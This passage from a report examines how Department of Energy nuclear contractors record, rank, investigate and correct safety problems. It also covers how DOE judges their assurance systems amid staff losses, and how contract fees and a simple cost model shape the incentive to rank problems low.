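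In 2023, five years after N3B won the cleanup contract at Los Alamos, its senior management asked for an independent review of its assurance system. According to GAO, the reviewers found that people were reluctant to enter problems in the system and that management pressed them to rank problems as low significance. Staff had a limited understanding of the system and generally saw it as a hindrance to their work. A separate review for the cleanup field office that year also found that N3B lacked effective ways to identify its own significant problems.

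A contractor can also record a problem but misclassify it. Four contractors in the Department of Energy study labeled hundreds of noncompliances as lessons learned, suggestions or optional "opportunities for improvement", and in many cases they then acted late or did nothing. Two cases involved widespread failures in programs for qualifying nuclear workers, and those failures remained unresolved for years. The contractors had not determined whether work by possibly unqualified people had affected nuclear safety.

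Late entries also cause trouble. Several contractors waited for a fact-finding report, which typically took about a month, before entering the problems behind an event. Nuclear power plants expect staff to enter a problem within a day of finding it.

Finally, someone has to notice when separate entries result from the same weakness. The assessors found 25 worsening trends that six contractors had not identified or resolved. The contractors' technical experts had left the search for trends to assurance staff, who looked for statistically significant increases. Those staff often lacked the technical knowledge to see that a few problems that looked different were related.

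### Ranking it

The contractors in the Department of Energy study used four to six significance levels. Each contractor had the level chosen by the person responsible for the problem, a board of specialists, or an assurance expert overseen by a board.

Contractors often make the mistake of ranking a problem by the harm it did instead of the harm it could have done. In one accident, a falling object hit a worker but caused no serious injury. The worker would probably have died if they had been standing a few inches closer. The contractor ranked the accident as an "adverse condition", although its own procedure required the higher rank of "serious adverse condition".

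Contractors ranked more than 90% of the reviewed problems correctly, but this figure shows little about how well they ranked the serious ones. If 95 out of 100 problems are minor, a contractor that ranks all 100 as minor will be right 95% of the time and miss every serious problem. Six contractors ranked up to 17% of their problems too low or gave too low a rank to some problems that could have had significant consequences. One contractor ranked 38% of its problems in conduct of operations too low.

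Contractors commonly had not used their top level for several years, even though they had problems that met their own criteria for it. Others set the threshold so high that it provided little warning. Some required their most rigorous methods only after a death or frequent injuries requiring long hospital stays.

Field offices rarely noticed when contractors ranked problems too low, and they often agreed with the ranking. Contractors and field offices do not always use the same scale. GAO found that the Idaho cleanup contractor had five significance levels while its field office had three, and that N3B had three while its field office had four. Officials at one field office said a contractor had ranked a problem too low, while another contractor had ranked one too high and done unnecessary analysis as a result. A contractor may also prefer a low rank because a higher one brings more attention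 and work.

A low rank can also keep later auditors from reviewing a problem. In 2022 DOE's Inspector General reported on all 40 problems that Los Alamos National Laboratory had ranked high significance from fiscal year 2017 to March 2021. With few exceptions, the laboratory had documented the causes and corrections. But according to the Department of Energy study, the laboratory's previous operator had given this rank to fewer than 1% of its problems, and the auditors had not reviewed the rest.

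### Finding the cause

For serious problems, contractors usually choose between two kinds of formal analysis. An apparent cause analysis is narrower, while a root cause analysis may also cover factors such as the organization's safety culture. The falling-object near miss required a root cause analysis, but the contractor did only an apparent cause analysis. Over the next three months, while that analysis continued, two more falling objects nearly killed people. The contractor ranked both events too low as well. The assessors concluded that the contractor could have prevented them by ranking the first event correctly and promptly addressing its causes.

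Eight of the nine contractors in the Department of Energy study found the causes of only 1% to 23% of their reviewed problems. Six had not done a root cause analysis in five years, although they had significant or complex problems. By comparison, a nuclear power plant does one or two a year, and three or four smaller analyses a month. Sites in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which is responsible for the Navy's reactors, analyze the causes of about a third to a half of their problems.

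DOE shares the blame because its rules were confusing. Its quality assurance order required contractors to identify the causes of problems and plan how to prevent the problems from recurring. But it also allowed a "graded approach", which DOE's *Managing Safety Issues* (2024) describes as matching the amount of analysis, documentation and action to the risk. Most contractors concluded that they did not need to find any cause for minor problems.

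A DOE guide says that contractors cannot reduce a requirement to nothing in this way, but the guide is not binding. Order 226.1B adds to the confusion because it requires a thorough analysis only for more significant findings. Nearly all the responsible DOE offices approved the contractors' interpretation. DOE has since revised the quality assurance order at least twice.

There are good reasons not to investigate every small fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program both let sites correct some minor problems without determining the cause, but they require sites to determine the cause of every event that must be reported to headquarters. Consolidated Nuclear Security, which ran Y-12, compromised by requiring the person responsible for each problem to use their judgment to identify its cause. The contractor expected this to take one or two hours for a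 minor problem.

The quality and speed of an analysis also matter. Some contractors recorded a "cause" that only restated the problem. Apparent cause analyses commonly took months, compared with about 30 days at nuclear power plants, and root cause analyses commonly took more than a year, compared with 30 to 60 days. At Hanford, a review of Central Plateau Cleanup Company's root cause evaluations from October 2022 to September 2023 found that they did not include enough detail about the reasoning. According to GAO, the corrections were inadequate as a result, including those for organizational behavior.

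When a contractor does not find out why equipment failed, the same equipment can fail again. Six contractors in the Department of Energy study had not determined why 90 structures or pieces of equipment could not do what their facilities' safety plans relied on them to do.

### Correcting it

Most corrections fixed the immediate fault but not its cause. After a mistake, for example, a contractor might brief current staff without changing the training course. The briefing may help for a while, but it won't reach people who join later.

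Sometimes the contractor's only action was to evaluate something, such as whether a procedure was good enough, and it then closed the problem without acting on the evaluation. Most contractors closed around 7% of problems without any correction. Some of these were nuclear safety problems, which the industry standard that contractors had adopted required them to correct.

Contractors did better on timeliness, reporting and acting on about 90% of the reviewed problems on time. However, six contractors were late with up to 14% of their problems or left potentially serious ones unresolved for long periods. Two contractors had left fire protection problems unresolved for more than ten years.

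Five contractors let the person responsible for correcting a problem extend the deadline several times with little or no justification, or without further approval from management. Nuclear power plants aim to finish corrections within six months, or by the next refueling shutdown if there is a good reason to wait, and extensions need approval from more senior managers.

Some delays are reasonable. A new fire system may take years to design and install, and a contractor can reduce the danger with temporary measures such as extra patrols. In the Department of Energy study, missing or inadequate temporary measures were among the most common failings in conduct of operations and hazardous energy control. The operator of Idaho National Laboratory had a better practice. When it significantly delayed a correction, a manager not responsible for the problem checked that the temporary measures were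 adequate and still in place.

### Checking the correction and closing the record

An effectiveness review checks whether a correction has worked. Contractors typically did this review six months after completing the last corrective action, which could be more than two years after someone identified the problem. In the falling-object case, the next two near misses came within three months. Interim reviews could reveal a failed correction sooner, and the assessors recommended them for corrections that take a long time.

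The Department of Energy study found that most effectiveness reviews for significant problems were adequate, but reviewers often checked only that the contractor had completed its planned actions or that a similar event had not happened again. If an accident is rare, going without another one is weak evidence that the correction worked. An accident that happens on average once every two years has about a 78% chance of not happening in a given six months, even if the correction did nothing. Washington River Protection Solutions avoided this problem by deciding in advance what would show that the correction had dealt with the cause.

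The last step is to close the record. The nine contractors kept supporting evidence for more than 87% of the problems reviewed. The figure was over 97% at three contractors where assurance staff checked the closing documents. The assessors found a few problems that contractors had closed on the promise of future action, for instance by moving the unfinished task to another tracking system.

Most contractors demanded extensive documentation even for trivial problems, which was more than DOE required. If a worker at a nuclear power plant forgets their safety glasses, the plant need only record what happened, that someone coached the worker, and that the worker then put the glasses on. The assessors thought DOE's contractors could save time this way and spend it on more serious problems.

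Central Plateau Cleanup Company had more trouble with closures. GAO reported that in January 2024 the company reviewed a sample of 33 problems from January 2022 to October 2023 that it had ranked at its two highest levels. It had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or 39%. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 25% to 56%, but GAO does not explain how the company chose the sample. The true rate could be lower if reviewers picked records that already looked suspicious.

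Even the low end of that range is high for problems at these two levels. Both require an analysis, a plan and corrective action, and the highest level also requires a follow-up. Hanford officials told GAO that a problem at the highest level should never happen again.

The contractor found these failures itself, which counts partly in the system's favor. Order 226.1B requires a way to check the assurance system, and here a check found the failures, but only after the contractor had closed the records. N3B's senior management likewise commissioned the review that found pressure to rank problems low.

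Regular checks appear to help. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions reviews 5% of certain closed problems every quarter, and the DOE field office independently assesses the results. UT-Battelle tests a sample at Oak Ridge every two years and has copied methods that Enterprise Assessments used at other sites. The Department of Energy study credited both contractors' checks with improving their performance. But these checks can find mistakes only in problems that somebody recorded. To find unrecorded problems, a contractor has to look at the work itself and ask the people who do it.

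## How the department judges an assurance system and adjusts its oversight

DOE decides how closely to check a contractor's work partly by judging how well the contractor checks itself. Under DOE Order 226.1B, line managers must tailor their oversight to the hazards of the site or activity, the degree of risk and the effectiveness of the contractor's assurance system. They must also give extra attention to work that could have severe consequences.

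Suppose two contractors run similar machine shops. One regularly finds and fixes its own unguarded blades, while the other waits for a federal inspector to point them out. The field office might inspect the careful contractor's shop twice a year and the other shop every month. A plutonium facility would need more inspections than either shop, even if the careful contractor ran it, because a mistake there could do much more harm.

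Field offices must use three kinds of evidence to judge a contractor: what they learn from following the work day to day, their own assessments of facilities and programs, and assessments of the assurance system. The order does not define an effective assurance system or explain how to weigh the evidence. In 2011, DOE's directives began to give line managers guidance instead of specific oversight requirements (Probst, 2024, *Targeted Assessment of Field Elements' Oversight and Evaluations of Contractor Assurance System*).

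### The minimum at nuclear facilities

According to GAO, DOE's directives require federal staff to do some of their own oversight of nuclear facilities to confirm that safety controls work, however strong the assurance system is.

In a nonbinding guide to acceptable ways of meeting its requirements, DOE calls the minimum level of oversight "baseline oversight" (Department of Energy, 2014). Federal staff should plan this oversight in advance and repeat it on a regular cycle, whatever the contractor's record. They should add "supplemental" oversight if performance declines, and "reactive" oversight after an accident or another specific event.

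The minimum level of federal oversight is low in practice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022), a report by the board's staff, found that for some kinds of work at operating facilities, DOE's directives required few checks more often than every three years. NNSA required an assessment of each safety management program at least every five years. There was no defined minimum for overseeing the assurance system itself.

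Some offices also told the board's staff that they "re-baseline" every year based on the contractor's recent performance. This defeats much of the purpose of a baseline, which is to protect DOE when a contractor's good record turns out to be wrong. The staff reviewed every site's assessment plan and thought most of the planned checks were supplemental or reactive. DOE later called this a reasonable observation.

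### A partly circular judgment

The tailoring rule is partly circular. DOE may check less if it judges the assurance system effective, but some of the evidence for that judgment, such as the contractor's trend reports, comes from the system itself.

For example, one contractor might have 20 serious problems and report four of them, while another has ten and reports all ten. A field office that looked only at the reports would think the contractor with 20 problems was doing better. It might then inspect that contractor less often, which would make the 16 unreported problems harder to find.

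NNSA has sometimes relied too heavily on contractors' assessments of themselves. Before the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant, the field office gave the contractor high security ratings in its quarterly reports based on the contractor's self-assessments, according to GAO. Another NNSA field office let its contractor assess the maturity of its own assurance system. A senior headquarters official who oversaw weapons programs did not know whether contractors or federal staff had produced some of the data he used, or whether anyone had verified it.

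The Office of Enterprise Assessments revised its criteria for reviewing federal oversight in August 2025. Department of Energy (2025) explains that reviewers had found line managers still relying on data from assurance systems without adequately verifying that the systems worked.

Direct inspections can remove this circularity, because federal employees who watch a job can compare what they see with what the contractor recorded. The order requires such inspections, so the rule as written is not circular. How circular it is in practice depends on how many inspections DOE carries out and whether it chooses them independently of the contractor's data.

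### NNSA's three-part test

NNSA's 2011 governance policy contained a more detailed version of the tailoring rule. For each activity, officials were to consider:

- the risk that something would go wrong and harm people, the environment or the mission
- the contractor's past performance in that activity
- the maturity of the assurance system, meaning how far officials could trust the contractor's information and its ability to find and fix its own weaknesses.

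The answers determined how much the department checked directly and how much it relied on the contractor's system. It was supposed to keep directly checking high-risk activities, such as nuclear safety and security, whatever the contractor's record. This was a sensible safeguard, since officials might judge both the contractor's past performance and the maturity of its system from the same flawed reports.

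For a study published in May 2015, GAO surveyed all seven NNSA field offices and visited four sites to examine how the test worked. GAO found that the policy did not explain how to rate maturity or past performance, and that headquarters had issued no further guidance. Two of the policy's chapters were still placeholders four years after NNSA issued it. Officials partly blamed leadership turnover, since NNSA had three acting administrators between January 2013 and April 2014.

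The field offices therefore wrote their own procedures. Five of the seven said they had complete procedures for rating maturity, but two of those five had only flowcharts or general descriptions, without defined levels. One office used a scale from "exceeds expectations" to "inadequate". Another rated each part of the system twice, for whether the contractor had put it in place and for whether it worked, using "fully meets", "partially meets" or "does not meet". Each method may have suited its own site, but NNSA could not easily compare the results.

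All seven offices relied heavily on contractors' systems to oversee business operations, which fits the policy. Three also relied on them significantly for safeguards and security. The survey did not separate high-hazard security work from the rest, so this reliance may have been less concerning than it sounds.

Headquarters used the affirmation reviews to check the field offices' judgments. Teams from program and field offices passed all three sites they reviewed: Sandia National Laboratories, the Nevada National Security Site and Y-12. At Y-12, the reviewers rated every element of federal oversight and four of the five elements of the contractor's system "fully meets."

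After the break-in, NNSA concluded that the reviewers had focused too much on whether an assurance system existed and had the right parts, and too little on whether it worked. NNSA stopped the reviews and began but never finished a project to evaluate effectiveness. Some field offices wanted headquarters to resume reviewing them. Officials at one said that preparing for an affirmation review had pushed them to write down their procedures and train their staff, and that they lost this incentive when the reviews stopped.

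GAO made five recommendations and NNSA agreed with them. GAO now lists all five as implemented:

- NNSA introduced peer reviews of field offices, starting with pilots in Nevada and at Lawrence Livermore in 2017.
- By October 2019 most field offices had updated their procedures for choosing how to oversee contractors.
- NNSA revised its rules on using assurance data to evaluate contractors' performance.
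- Two studies assessed how many staff it needed.
- A policy revision in December 2024 finally described how to assess risk, past performance and maturity, more than nine years after the recommendation.

This is real progress, but it mostly shows that NNSA now has the guidance it lacked. Without some independent measure of how well assurance systems work, it is hard to tell whether field offices now judge them more accurately.

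### The Safety Board staff's review

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board staff found a similar gap across several parts of DOE in 2022. They reviewed how federal officials at headquarters and field offices, in both NNSA and the cleanup program, evaluated the assurance systems, but did not examine the systems directly. DOE was relying on the systems "without a sufficient, documented federal assessment basis" for considering them reliable.

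Most of the federal self-assessments the staff read checked compliance, not effectiveness. A reviewer checking compliance might ask whether an office has an annual inspection plan, but judging effectiveness also requires knowing whether the inspections happened and whether problems were getting worse in areas nobody had inspected. In 2021, for example, an internal NNSA review found that two of the five areas it examined at headquarters did not meet expectations. It still concluded that the organizations were carrying out their nuclear safety responsibilities effectively, without explaining how it reached that conclusion despite the two failures.

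Field offices varied a good deal in how they judged assurance systems. The Los Alamos cleanup office's procedures had no criteria for doing so. The Carlsbad Field Office, which oversees an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, had five criteria, but the staff found no documented review that used them.

The NNSA Production Office, which oversaw Y-12 and the Pantex weapons plant, had the most developed method. It had scored its contractor's assurance system 28 on a scale of 1 to 30, with 30 the least effective. It used this score to decide how much extra federal oversight every other area of work needed. This is how the tailoring rule should work, because a bad rating leads to more checking, but the board's staff questioned whether the office had enough people to do it.

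In its reply, *Report on DOE's, Including NNSA's, Evaluation of Federal Safety Oversight Processes* (April 2023), DOE called existing oversight adequate but agreed that it should develop updated criteria for judging assurance systems, possibly with numerical thresholds. It planned to build the criteria from tools developed by EFCOG, the contractors' own association.

Letting contractors supply the starting point for their own evaluation is also circular. It may still be reasonable, since contractors know these systems well and the Safety Board's staff thought the tools were good. But the tools do not set a threshold for an effective system, so DOE would have to choose one. In January 2026, officials at the cleanup program's headquarters told GAO they knew of no concrete action to develop the criteria.

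### Three cleanup contracts

Every two years, the cleanup program asks each field office and its contractors for an effectiveness declaration, which states whether the assurance system and the related safety management system work. Headquarters provides a template but lets each field office choose its own method. Headquarters considered a comprehensive review every two years but decided these systems were important enough to need continuous monitoring by the field offices. The Department of Energy acknowledged that this leads to differences in how field offices evaluate them.

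In its August 2026 audit, GAO examined how this works at Idaho, Los Alamos and Hanford. The auditors read the declarations for 2021 and 2022, the most recent available at the time, and compared them with other federal and contractor records. They also interviewed officials and contractors and visited Idaho. The results do not generalize to other contracts.

Idaho and Hanford declared their systems generally effective, while Los Alamos did not reach a conclusion. None of the three declarations defined effectiveness or gave criteria for it, and the auditors could not work out how the field offices and contractors had reached their conclusions.

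The Idaho field office wrote in its declaration that the assurance system provided evidence that work was safe, secure and compliant, but included no objective evidence to support this. The declaration also quoted a quarterly evaluation that found a need for "improved rigor and discipline" after a number of abnormal events, including a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy.

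Idaho also had the 15 radiological events between June 2024 and February 2025, most of them during routine work. They put workers at risk of overexposure and could have spread contamination. An Idaho official thought the case showed how an assurance system can reveal a worrying trend. GAO pointed out that one could also call the system ineffective, because 15 events occurred before anyone identified the trend.

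Both readings are plausible, and which is right depends on how quickly a good system should detect a pattern. Suppose DOE had expected contractors to investigate any three similar events within 60 days. If the 15 events were evenly spaced, the third came about five weeks after the first and 12 more followed, so the system was much too slow by that standard. If DOE had expected contractors only to notice such a trend within a year, the system would have met the standard. The events happened after the period that the declaration covered, so they cannot show that its rating was wrong at the time.

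**Hanford.** The field office called the contractor's system "fully implemented", which describes whether the system is in place more than whether it works. The contractor called its system effective. But the field office also reported that poor work planning and operations had led to several incidents, and that it had formally asked the contractor for a plan to correct them. The contractor later reviewed closed problems and found that some of the most serious had been closed improperly, which is another reason to doubt the rating.

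The Los Alamos field office confirmed that the contractor, N3B, had an assurance system, but did not say whether it was effective. The office listed several concerns, including that N3B's metrics were too basic to provide much information about risk. It also acknowledged that its own oversight did not focus on whether the system worked.

In 2023 N3B discovered a widespread breakdown in its training and qualification program, which affected three nuclear facilities. Some workers were not properly qualified for their tasks, including handling nuclear materials. A stop-work order followed, and waste disposal and environmental cleanup fell 90 days behind. A field office official told the auditors that a stop-work order suggests an assurance system is not functioning well. But N3B found the breakdown itself, so, as with the events at Idaho, it is unclear whether the case shows the system failing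 or working.

Los Alamos appears worst of the three sites in the ratings, partly because its field office examined more closely. In February 2023 the office hired an independent reviewer to evaluate N3B's system and the office's own oversight, and it included the results in its declaration. A field office without such a review might have found less to criticize. The ratings therefore do not show which of the three sites had the best assurance system.

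### A survey of contractors and officials

EFCOG surveyed contractor and DOE staff in March 2026 and found that both groups wanted clearer expectations and evaluation criteria. Among the DOE respondents, 39% wanted more clarity about federal expectations, such as what counts as a well-performing system.

According to GAO, 62% of contractor staff thought their assurance systems were "effective", while 67% of DOE staff thought the systems were "somewhat effective".

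These percentages come from only 37 contractor staff and 24 DOE staff, so 62% is about 23 people and 67% is 16. Most of the people invited did not reply, and the DOE group consisted of contacts of EFCOG's member companies. The difference is in the direction one would expect if contractors rate themselves generously, but the survey is too small and selective to show how large it is across the department.

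### What headquarters knows

The cleanup program's headquarters has not carried out a schedule of field office assessments since 2020. It drew up no annual schedules from 2020 to 2023. The 2024 and 2025 schedules included assessments of the effectiveness declarations, but officials told GAO that they had not carried them out.

Headquarters asked for the 2021 and 2022 declarations in April 2023, but officials were unsure when or how they would formally assess them. By May 2026, officials had received the 2024 and 2025 declarations from all but one field office and planned an informal review.

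Officials said they had given priority to other work. They carried out required assessments, such as those before a nuclear facility starts or restarts, and sent staff to help field offices that lacked people or expertise. That may have been the best use of a small staff, but it meant headquarters was not systematically checking whether the field offices' ratings of assurance systems were sound.

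The three levels also keep separate records of problems, and these differ greatly in size.

| Who kept the list | What it covered | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Central Plateau Cleanup Company | Problems the contractor identified at Hanford | 2,734 in fiscal 2024 and 1,908 in fiscal 2025 |
| Hanford field office | Problems it tracked for this contractor | 346 in fiscal 2024 and 320 in fiscal 2025 |
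| Cleanup program headquarters | Problems it tracked for all cleanup contractors at Hanford | 24 in 2024 and 2025 together |

Over the two years, the contractor identified 4,642 problems, and the field office tracked 666 for that contractor. Headquarters had 24 on its list. The contractor identified about seven problems for each one the field office tracked, and about 193 for each one on headquarters' list.

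The counts do not show that headquarters saw one in 193 of the contractor's problems. Headquarters' list includes problems found by its own assessments and by independent bodies such as Enterprise Assessments and the Safety Board, and it covers every cleanup contractor at Hanford. The field office can also find problems that the contractor missed. Some problems may appear on all three lists, but GAO does not report how many. One headquarters entry might also describe a general weakness that accounts for dozens of entries in the contractor's system.

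A rising ratio also doesn't necessarily mean closer oversight. The field office tracked about 13 problems for every 100 the contractor identified in fiscal 2024, and about 17 in fiscal 2025. The field office tracked fewer problems in the second year, and the ratio rose only because the contractor's count fell faster.

There is evidence that the short list of problems headquarters tracks omits some of the most important ones. Headquarters does not need to hear about every minor problem, but it tracked none at all for Idaho in 2024 and 2025, when the 15 radiological events occurred. Its officials also did not know about the concerns that two independent reviews had raised about N3B's assurance system, although the Los Alamos field office had commissioned both reviews.

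Officials could not explain how they chose which problems to track, beyond saying that they considered agency priorities and a "proper mix". When the auditors asked for examples of information from field offices about assurance systems, officials gave them briefing slides that mostly covered cleanup progress. Two of the three briefings for the selected sites did not mention assurance systems.

Collecting more data would not be enough, because sites use different definitions and metrics. Contractors already report to the cleanup program on safety performance, with indicators such as whether they finished assessments on time. But they negotiate the indicators with the program, typically every year, and headquarters had not used the reports for oversight. In fiscal 2026, headquarters began asking field offices about the reports.

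In 2022 the Hanford field office standardized the significance levels and other terms its contractors use. Officials said this was difficult because the contractors disagreed about the terms, but it let the office compare contractors and analyze trends across the site. Headquarters officials thought that standardizing the whole program would be useful but hard under existing contracts.

GAO made four recommendations to the cleanup program:

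- Define effectiveness and evaluate assurance systems against specific, measurable criteria.
- Document what information headquarters needs from field offices and how it will use it to tailor oversight, and standardize key terms and metrics.
- Design and carry out schedules for assessing field offices, including their oversight of assurance systems.
- Use contracts to set clear expectations for assurance systems, with consequences for contractors that do not meet them.

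DOE agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations and said it would develop specific criteria, standardize terms and assess field office oversight. GAO lists the recommendations as open. DOE had already promised criteria in 2023, so its agreement is only modest evidence that it will produce them soon.

### Fewer people to check

The cleanup program has been losing the people who would do this work. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that 409 staff left in fiscal 2025, 312 of them through the Deferred Resignation Program, a government-wide program for employees who agreed to resign. Almost half of the 409 worked in occupations GAO considers critical to the program's mission. Fourteen nuclear engineers left, and the cleanup program had 19 at the end of the year.

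The overall vacancy rate was 45%, measured against the number of staff the program said in 2023 that it needed. Among the field offices in the August 2026 audit, the rate was 38% at Idaho, 46% at Hanford and 62% at Los Alamos. At headquarters it was 39%.

The program planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, less than half the number needed to replace the 416 by which its staff shrank over the previous two years. In March 2026, program head Tim Walsh mentioned a smaller number, 90 to 100, in connection with a planned reorganization. Barber (2026), in *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds*, also reports that new staff take a long time to become useful. Hanford officials said that someone with two to five years at the site can still count as a new hire, and federal directors of some large projects there can take up to ten years to qualify fully.

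The vacancy rate could also fall without hiring. As of March 2026 the program was reassessing how many staff it needed, and a lower estimate would eliminate some vacant positions. The program did not plan to change the amount of work to match.

The tailoring rule lets DOE check less when it has reason to trust a contractor's assurance system. Officials told GAO, however, that they expect to rely more on these systems particularly because of staff shortages, which do not make contractors' reports any more accurate.

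DOE was already using assurance systems this way before the recent losses. In 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board staff found that every office they reviewed had needed positions unfilled. The offices' staffing plans listed heavier reliance on assurance systems as one way to cope with the vacancies. The staff thought this could help if DOE showed that the systems were effective, but found too few documented assessments to justify the heavier reliance.

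A shortage of inspectors could also bias the ratings. If a field office rates a system poor, it has to check more of the work itself, as the NNSA Production Office did. An office with 62% of its positions vacant would find that difficult, so it may be tempted to give a better rating. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. The Los Alamos office, which had the highest vacancy rate of the three in 2025, had earlier written the most critical declaration. Still, vague criteria would make such a bias hard to detect.

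### What a measurable criterion could look like

A measurable criterion needs a threshold and a consequence for exceeding it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board staff gave the example of counting findings that stay open for more than 180 days, but DOE would still have to set the threshold and the consequence. It might decide that if more than ten serious findings pass the 180-day limit, the contractor must produce a recovery plan and the field office must inspect the affected work every month until the number falls.

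The staff also suggested measuring how often corrected problems return. This measure is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a limit on how long problems stay open, which a contractor can meet by closing records too early. The improper closures that Central Plateau Cleanup Company found at Hanford would have improved its score on the 180-day measure.

Criteria based on evidence from outside the contractor's system would reduce the circularity most. Federal staff could, for example, observe a random selection of jobs, write down the problems they find and check how many the contractor had already recorded. If they found 50 problems and the contractor had recorded 30 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. DOE could set a minimum rate in advance and reduce its checks only for contractors that meet it.

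Inspectors using this method may miss the same subtle problems as the contractor, which would make the detection rate look too high. Fifty problems of all kinds would also show little about rare, catastrophic ones. The method also requires federal staff with enough time and knowledge to watch the work, and the cleanup program increasingly lacks such staff.

Officials warned GAO about judging assurance systems by counting things the contractor already reports, though this takes less work. They said contractors have an interest in presenting favorable metrics and may leave out unfavorable ones, and that raw numbers can mislead without context. A target for the number of self-assessments could reward quantity over quality. One cleanup contractor has been streamlining its assessments to concentrate on doing them well, and its field office agrees with the approach, but the contractor's rating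 would fall if DOE judged assurance systems by the number of assessments.

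## How pay and penalties affect what contractors report

Contractors have a financial reason to present favorable metrics, because DOE's ratings help determine how much they earn. But DOE also offers lower penalties to contractors that report their own violations, which gives them a reason to disclose problems.

### Costs plus a fee

DOE pays a contractor a fee and reimburses its allowable costs, such as wages and equipment, so the government generally bears the risk that the work will cost more than planned.

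All three cleanup contracts in GAO's 2026 audit work this way. Some DOE contracts have a base fee plus an award that depends on performance. Others start with a negotiated fee and adjust it by a formula that compares actual costs with a target.

A yearly performance plan usually sets out what DOE will rate. Some criteria are objective, such as cost, schedule and technical results. DOE uses subjective ratings for things that are harder to measure, such as safety, quality assurance and program management. For example, a plan might offer a contractor $4 million for emptying ten waste tanks by September and $1 million more if DOE rates its management highly. DOE has to use judgment to decide how well the contractor finds and reports its own problems.

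The assurance system usually counts toward the ratings under these subjective categories. In a March 2021 memorandum, the cleanup program advised basing any fee for assurance on clearly defined outcomes, such as whether the system was controlling the work and managing risks.

Self-assessment has a larger role in the University of California's contract to run Berkeley Lab. The contract calls it the "principal means" of determining whether the university is doing the required work and meeting its performance targets. The university and DOE agree on the targets each year, but DOE can set them alone if they cannot agree. DOE considers the self-assessment in its annual rating, but it can also use peer reviews, outside audits and its own observations.

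A frank self-assessment could lower the university's rating and, because the results can also affect DOE's oversight, lead to more inspections. The university could fare worse if it submits a misleading one and the other evidence contradicts it.

### What good assurance was worth in three cleanup contracts

GAO found that none of the three contracts had a separate rating for the assurance system in fiscal years 2022 through 2024.

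At Idaho, the field office considered the contractor assurance system when rating quality assurance or program management. The fees that covered the system, along with other things, were worth $1 million in 2022, $5.2 million in 2023 and $2 million in 2024. The contract averaged about $430 million a year, so the largest of these fees was about 1.2% of its average annual value. At Los Alamos, the management category was worth about $278,000 in fiscal 2022, or roughly 0.13% of the contractor's average annual funding. These percentages understate the incentive somewhat, because most of the contract money reimburses costs and the fee is what the contractor can hope to keep.

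The Hanford field office relied on annual ratings in a government-wide database of contractors' past performance. Officials there said a fee added for fiscal 2025 covered the assurance system, but GAO found that the fee language did not mention the system.

DOE withheld some fee at both Idaho and Los Alamos during the three years. GAO found no evidence that the assurance system was a reason, although the Los Alamos records lacked a detailed explanation. Contracting officers at all three sites could not recall marking a contractor down because of its assurance system.

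The Los Alamos fee document for fiscal 2023 listed better participation in the assurance system as a strength. That same year, the contractor's own review found that the system was less mature than it should have been and that managers had not adequately embraced it. GAO considers the two assessments contradictory. Both could be true, since a poor system can still improve, but the contractor's managers might reasonably have concluded from the fee document that DOE was satisfied.

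Officials gave several reasons for not attaching specific consequences to the assurance system. Headquarters officials said judging a system is subjective, and they thought it was enough to require contractors to have one. Subjectivity is a weak reason, because DOE already pays fees based on subjective ratings of management. A contracting officer at one site said other things had priority, which is easier to defend because DOE cannot offer the same money for both good assurance and emptying tanks.

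DOE already has contract tools it could apply to assurance systems. Cleanup contracts can include clauses that define an acceptable business system and let DOE withhold payment if a flaw seriously affects DOE's ability to rely on the system's information. GAO suggests that DOE could use the same section of the contract for assurance systems, or set specific expectations for them in the yearly performance plan. In fiscal 2025, the Los Alamos contract gained "fee gates", which prevent the contractor from earning part of its fee unless it meets a minimum standard. DOE could presumably create a gate for assurance.

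To use any of these tools, DOE must decide what makes an assurance system effective. DOE told GAO that it would review its contract mechanisms and identify any appropriate changes, which does not commit it to making any.

### When it pays to rank a problem low

GAO warns that a lack of clear expectations and consequences increases moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. For example, contractors might underreport risks or overstate their progress.

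In a simple model, a contractor finds a serious problem and must assign it a significance level. A correct ranking requires an analysis that costs C. The contractor can avoid that cost by ranking the problem low, but with probability p, DOE will discover the incorrect ranking and the contractor will lose L in fees, penalties or future business. The expected loss is pL, so ranking the problem low is profitable when C is greater than pL.

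For illustration, if C were $40,000 and L were $500,000, ranking the problem low would pay if the chance of detection were below 8% (40,000 / 500,000 = 0.08).

Suppose the field office reviews one in ten low-ranked problems and always recognizes a wrong rank. The expected loss from ranking a problem too low is $50,000, so the contractor saves $10,000 by ranking it correctly. If the office loses a third of its staff, as the cleanup program did between fiscal 2023 and 2025, and reviews a third fewer problems, the chance of detection falls to 6.7% and the expected loss to about $33,000. Ranking the problem too low now saves the contractor about $7,000. To make correct ranking save money again without more reviews, DOE would have to raise L above $600,000.

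The real L could be much smaller. If the Los Alamos contractor could lose only the $278,000 management fee, the threshold would rise from 8% to about 14%. If DOE never reduces a fee because of poor assurance, extra reviews may still find problems, but they give the contractor no financial reason to rank those problems correctly.

C also includes more than the price of the analysis, which DOE may reimburse. Delay may cost the contractor more. Suppose the engineers who would empty the last waste tank have to spend three weeks on the analysis instead, and this raises the chance of missing the September deadline by ten percentage points. With $4 million at stake, the delay costs the contractor an expected $400,000. If L is still $500,000, the contractor gains by ranking the problem low unless DOE has at least an 80% chance of catching it. A large reward for finishing on time can therefore discourage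 reporting, even if nobody at DOE intended it to.

### What the model leaves out

Many people would report a serious problem even if doing so cost their employer money, especially if the problem could kill a colleague. This model does not explain well why the contractors at Los Alamos and Hanford both carried out reviews that exposed failings in their own systems.

Reputation and contract renewal can make L much larger than one year's fee. Other agencies can see a contractor's ratings, and Ames Laboratory's operator earned 15 contract extensions through good performance. But these rewards can tempt a contractor to hide a problem until DOE has decided on the next extension.

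An accident can also reveal a wrong rank without an inspection. This possibility raises both p and L for the most dangerous problems, though a problem that rarely causes accidents may stay hidden for years.

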